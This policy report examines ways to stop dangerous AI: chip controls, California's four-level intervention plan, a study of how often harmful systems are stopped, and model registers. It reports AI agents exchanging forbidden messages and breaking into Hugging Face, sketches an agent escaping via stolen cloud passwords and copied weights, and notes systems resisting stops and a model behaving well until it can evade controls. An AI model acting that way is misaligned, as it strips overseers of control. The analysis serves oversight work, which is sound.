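| Low, without even a working prototype | 8 | Location checks and usage limits built into chips, models that run only on approved hardware |

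These grades are preliminary estimates, and CSET's later report is more hopeful about location checks. The grades also measure only technical difficulty. Tracking where leading AI researchers go and whom they work for gets the highest grade, but many democracies would find it intolerable. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand governments' power over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusive measures and might be impossible.

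Barnett and colleagues' simplest plan is to stop making new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced ones. These factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rival countries could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use, without inspecting anyone's software. The researchers believe this could delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if the world had not already made enough chips to build it. In 2025 they expected the supply of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so the plan becomes less effective the longer production continues.

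Some leaders of AI companies also want to be able to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted more time, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with rival countries. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's, which could reach an agreement. In September several Anthropic researchers warned that AI outside human control could destroy humanity, according to Axios.

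Both executives' companies have continued to build more capable models and would benefit commercially from keeping chips from Chinese competitors. Still, Amodei identifies the difficulty. OpenAI could halt part of its training for two weeks after the July break-in, but a company that stopped for a year would expect others to overtake it.

### The dispute over the chip supply

Supporters of chip controls regard the supply of chips as the one practical switch for AI as a whole, because chips are harder to copy than model weights. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Data centres with large numbers of these chips need as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide.

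Critics fear that whoever controls that switch might abuse it. A government could withhold licences from a rival country in a trade dispute, or from a company it disliked. Sharing the decision among several governments would make abuse harder, but the effect would depend heavily on how many signatures a licence needs. If five governments held keys and all five had to sign, any one of them could stop every chip by refusing. If one signature was enough, stopping the chips would require all five to refuse. Requiring three signatures would avoid both extremes, but a bloc of three governments could still shut out the other two.

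Deliberate sabotage is another concern, but some strategists want governments to rely on it. Superintelligence Strategy, a plan that Barnett and colleagues assess, would have states deter one another from building dangerously powerful AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. This would not require a treaty or a new chip. But each government would have to judge from outside how close its rival was to building such AI, and attacking a data centre on a false alarm could start a war.

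People will also try to evade any control on chips. CSET calls it "indisputable" that smugglers are already diverting chips to China and other unauthorised destinations. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Ansari explains that a model may make up for less training by working longer on each question or trying many answers. In his example, a model could match one trained a hundred times as much. A limit on the computing power used for training would miss that model.

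Controls on chips can therefore delay the next generation of models more reliably than they can stop a model that people have already copied. Even delaying new models requires governments to know where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon, because each year's sales add more chips that officials would have to find later. Huizenga's text would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to record the location and current user of every exported AI chip. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory, since countries that later agreed to a halt could use it to check that others were complying.

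## California's plan for intervention at several levels

California's government has proposed that AI companies prepare and test ways of intervening at several points in the systems they already run. The plan grew out of a request for a kill switch. It could start sooner than off switches built into chips, which are years away.

California's legislature first passed a shutdown requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Analysts for the California Assembly explained that this covered only models the developer controlled, so downloaded copies would not have contained an off switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

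In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers file safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policy while waiting may leave the public exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but SB 53 is also meant to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose it.

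A year later there was much more evidence, including the break-in at Hugging Face. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four changes to the law. Companies might have to host independent inspectors, have their safety documents verified, report more kinds of incident, and build a "kill switch" that inspectors would check continually.

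### What the state's report proposes

The agency worked with California's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who designs legal and technical systems for regulating AI. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, concluded that a single switch would not be enough. It proposed that each company keep a tested protocol for intervening at four levels: the computing that runs a model, the agents built on it, access to the model inside the company, and its deployment to customers.

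The two emergencies of that summer support this conclusion. The government feared what members of the public might do with Fable 5, so withdrawing it from customers dealt with the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so withdrawing all of OpenAI's products from sale would not have stopped them.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the order would take effect before a court reviewed it. A company could not keep a dangerous model running while it challenged the order. But if the alarm was false, customers would lose the model before any judge had seen the evidence, and the length of a mistaken shutdown would depend largely on how quickly a court must hear the case.

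Independent verification organisations would inspect companies during training, development and deployment to check whether they met minimum standards set by the state. California already has a law for certifying such organisations, which took its final form on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). But the responsible agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria applicants must meet. If the legislature made inspections compulsory early in 2027, there might be nobody certified to carry them out.

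The report leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive reactions, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI counts this among the key design questions. A verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The state could avoid this by assigning verifiers itself and charging developers a fee. Bullock had expected the kill switch proposals to be "kind of silly", but thought the report was useful on how emergency shutdown powers should work.

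The report also recommends that companies report more kinds of incident, and sooner. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to analysts for the California Assembly. Newsom's order specifically asked about loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. OpenAI's agents were exchanging forbidden messages weeks before they attacked anyone, and a company can easily decide that such messages have harmed nobody and need not be reported.

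Another recommendation would apply the rules to any company that invests heavily in AI research, regardless of its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, welcomed this recommendation. The change would close a gap in the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which might not cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use.

The most far-reaching proposal would give the state a standby power to cap the use of AI for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The cap would slow the development of new models rather than shut down existing ones, giving verifiers and lawmakers more time to understand each model before its successor appeared.

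### What the legislature has done since

Lawmakers introduced several bills on 7 December, shortly after they were sworn in. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two in detail. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to place independent auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models.

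Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more aggressive. It would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The government could adjust the limits and might eventually cap how fast capabilities grow. Limiting the share has a weakness, since a company that doubles its computing also doubles its research allowance. SB 11 would go further and impose a moratorium.

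Mowshowitz endorses both AB 1 and SB 27. A year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself, so someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept it.

The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on standards, verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". AVERI wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

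A California law could cover much of the AI industry, because by Newsom's count 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. It could not apply to a developer that does no business there, and Congress could override it.

### Matching an incident to a level

A protocol with four points of intervention is useful only if someone can choose between them quickly. To help with that choice, Feldgoise and colleagues divide the equipment and software behind an AI system into levels, from the chips up to the programs through which a model acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the organisation that can carry out a stop, which may not be the model's developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad interventions.

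The table applies this idea to California's four points of intervention. The computing examples are from Feldgoise and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

| Where to intervene | Likely owner | Narrow step | Broad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |
| Agents | Company running the agents' software | Cancel one agent's passwords | Halt every agent |
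| Internal access | Developer | Remove one team's access to a model | Stop all use of the model inside the company |
| Deployment | Developer or cloud company selling the model | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from all customers |

If a customer uses a commercial model to write malware and the developer's monitor traces the requests to one account, the narrowest useful step is to suspend that account. When the customer bought access through a cloud company, that company may control the account, so the developer has to know whom to call there. Staff then check for similar requests elsewhere.

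If the customer comes back under another name, the developer could block the customer's internet address. But thousands of people at a university or on a mobile network may share one address, so this would also cut off innocent users. Another option is to block that type of request for everyone, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5. Ordering the model withdrawn would cut off every customer because of one, so it makes sense only if the misuse is serious and keeps getting past the narrower measures.

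An escaped agent is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent in an internal test finds a password for an outside cloud service and starts a program there. The developer can stop the software that carries out the agent's commands, but the program on the outside service keeps running. How to stop that program depends on where its instructions come from:

- If the program sends requests back to the developer's model, the developer can refuse them. The program may still finish any commands it has already received.
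- If the agent copied the model weights to the outside service, the program no longer needs the developer. The cloud company has to suspend the machines.

The developer may not know at first which of these has happened, so it should cancel every password the agent could have seen, refuse the program's requests and ask the cloud company to suspend the machines, all at about the same time. If it closes one route an hour before the others, the agent's program can move in that hour. The cloud company also needs a quick way to confirm that the developer's request is genuine, and both companies should preserve their records for investigators.

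Afterwards they have to look for new logins, unexplained computing charges and copies of the weights. If they cannot rule out other copies, the developer may need to halt all its agents and close internal access to the model. That would disrupt research, but customers would keep their service. Once copies are running with several cloud companies in different countries, there is no single owner to contact.

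### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez has the best evidence on what is missing when nobody stops a harmful system. He took 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, and used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400 by what had stopped each system and, if nothing had, whether anyone could have. Perez resolved differences between their classifications under rules he had registered beforehand, and decided many of the hardest cases himself.

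Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. He found no stop in 972 of these, about 80%. His definition of a stop is strict. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez classes the incident as having no stop because the harm was already over.

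People or institutions carried out 209 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew products, regulators and courts issued orders, and service providers cut systems off. The other 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but would have required legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or technology (126) that did not exist. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it.

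The balance is very different for physical harm and for agents, which in Perez's study include self-driving vehicles and robots. The table divides the same 632 incidents in two ways.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Number | Share lacking legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% |
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 286 | 83% |
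| Physical harm | 64 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 538 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 59 | 58% |
| Agents | 35 | 14% |

This pattern favours California's approach of combining legal powers with a tested protocol. If a company has no technical means of stopping its agents, an official order to stop them achieves nothing. But there is little evidence on software agents. In 30 of the 35 agent incidents, the technology for a stop was missing, and 23 of those involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

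Agents were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for other systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people watch autonomous machines more closely or because the machines pose greater risks. He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

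The study has serious limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and companies have little reason to report a system they quietly stopped before it did harm. The true share of dangerous situations without a stop may therefore be well below 80%. The two language models agreed in about 80% of cases on what stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

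The finding about legal authority depends heavily on Perez's choice to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. He did so because no law required platforms to act across borders, although he accepts that platforms have no reliable technology for screening such content in advance. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 legal gaps as technical would make the two groups equal. Most of the legal gaps involve ordinary software or online content, so California's plan, which focuses on the most powerful models, would leave many of them open.

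Perez's survey of forty instruments for governing AI also suggests that legal powers are scarce. Seven of the instruments have binding stop requirements, but only the laws of the European Union, Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. The seven include a California law on labelling AI-generated content, but not SB 53.

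Vietnam divides the responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the government may require them to do so. The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so its count understates regulators' power. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021.

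### A register that controls the market

In 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly had already proposed another form of continuous control, a national registry of large AI models. Developers would confidentially give the government information about each model, such as its size, training and known abilities. It would be illegal to offer or use an unregistered model.

If the government removed a model from the register, cloud companies would have to stop hosting it and businesses would have to stop using it. The regulator would not need to find and disable every copy, because customers and suppliers would have their own legal reasons to check the register. Aviation regulators have a similar power to withdraw an aircraft's permission to fly.

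This would work better than a stop button against an uncooperative developer, which would quickly lose its lawful customers. It would not stop a criminal who already had the weights. Removing a model that thousands of organisations relied on would also be very disruptive, so the regulator would need milder options, such as restricting the model to certain uses or giving customers time to switch. A register takes effect only when customers read it and act, which would have been too slow for the July break-in.

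### Preparing society to absorb the harm

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less faith in controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive e-mail usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put the main defences in e-mail filters, browsers and the accounts that criminals try to break into.

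Such defences work whichever model the attacker uses, including an open-weight one that nobody can recall. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this creates single points of failure. The PHP emergency is a good example of resilience, since early patches and short shutdowns protected many websites even though nobody could disarm the attackers.

Resilience and off switches also support each other. Under the stopping rule, a stop that causes 50 units of harm and would avert 100 is justified only if the alarm has at least a 50% chance of being true. If better defences cut the threatened harm to 60 and a tested fallback cuts the harm from stopping to 10, the threshold falls to about 17%.

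The argument is weaker for a disaster from which society could not recover. It also assumes that institutions will have time to adapt, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades. But AI found ways to exploit a memory flaw in PHP before PHP's volunteer maintainers had agreed on a repair. Defences that need years of investment may not be ready when the attacks come.

### Objections to relying on layers

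California's four points of intervention could all fail together because each depends on someone noticing the danger. If a developer's monitoring misses an agent, nobody will cancel its passwords, disconnect its chips or close internal access to the model. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, points out that the California and federal proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Verifiers could help, but only if they have their own access to the agents' records, because the company's reports will leave out whatever the company missed.

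Responsibility can also become unclear when many organisations can intervene. A cloud company may assume the developer is handling an alert, while the developer waits for the state. Verifiers could make this worse if a company's staff treat a recent inspection as proof that a strange alert is harmless. Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution coordinates its use. California could reduce the problem by naming one official to coordinate a response and requiring each company to name someone on duty who can act without waiting for that official.

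Speed is a harder problem. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that standards, verification and disclosure may be too slow without emergency powers. The new plan adds those powers, but an official still has to receive a report, judge it and issue an order. The July attack spread through Hugging Face's systems in about 13 hours, so a company could have met SB 53's 24-hour deadline and still reported the attack after most of the damage was done. Automatic limits and on-call staff have to handle the first hours, with state orders reserved for companies that do not act or incidents that involve several companies.

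A very capable system might defeat the layers even if everyone acted quickly. Verifiers test each control against the models they have, and a more capable model may find a way around several controls at once, or behave well until it finds one. The proposed cap on automated research could delay such a system. But officials would have to impose the cap before they had proof of the danger, and companies could oppose it by citing a record of passing every inspection.
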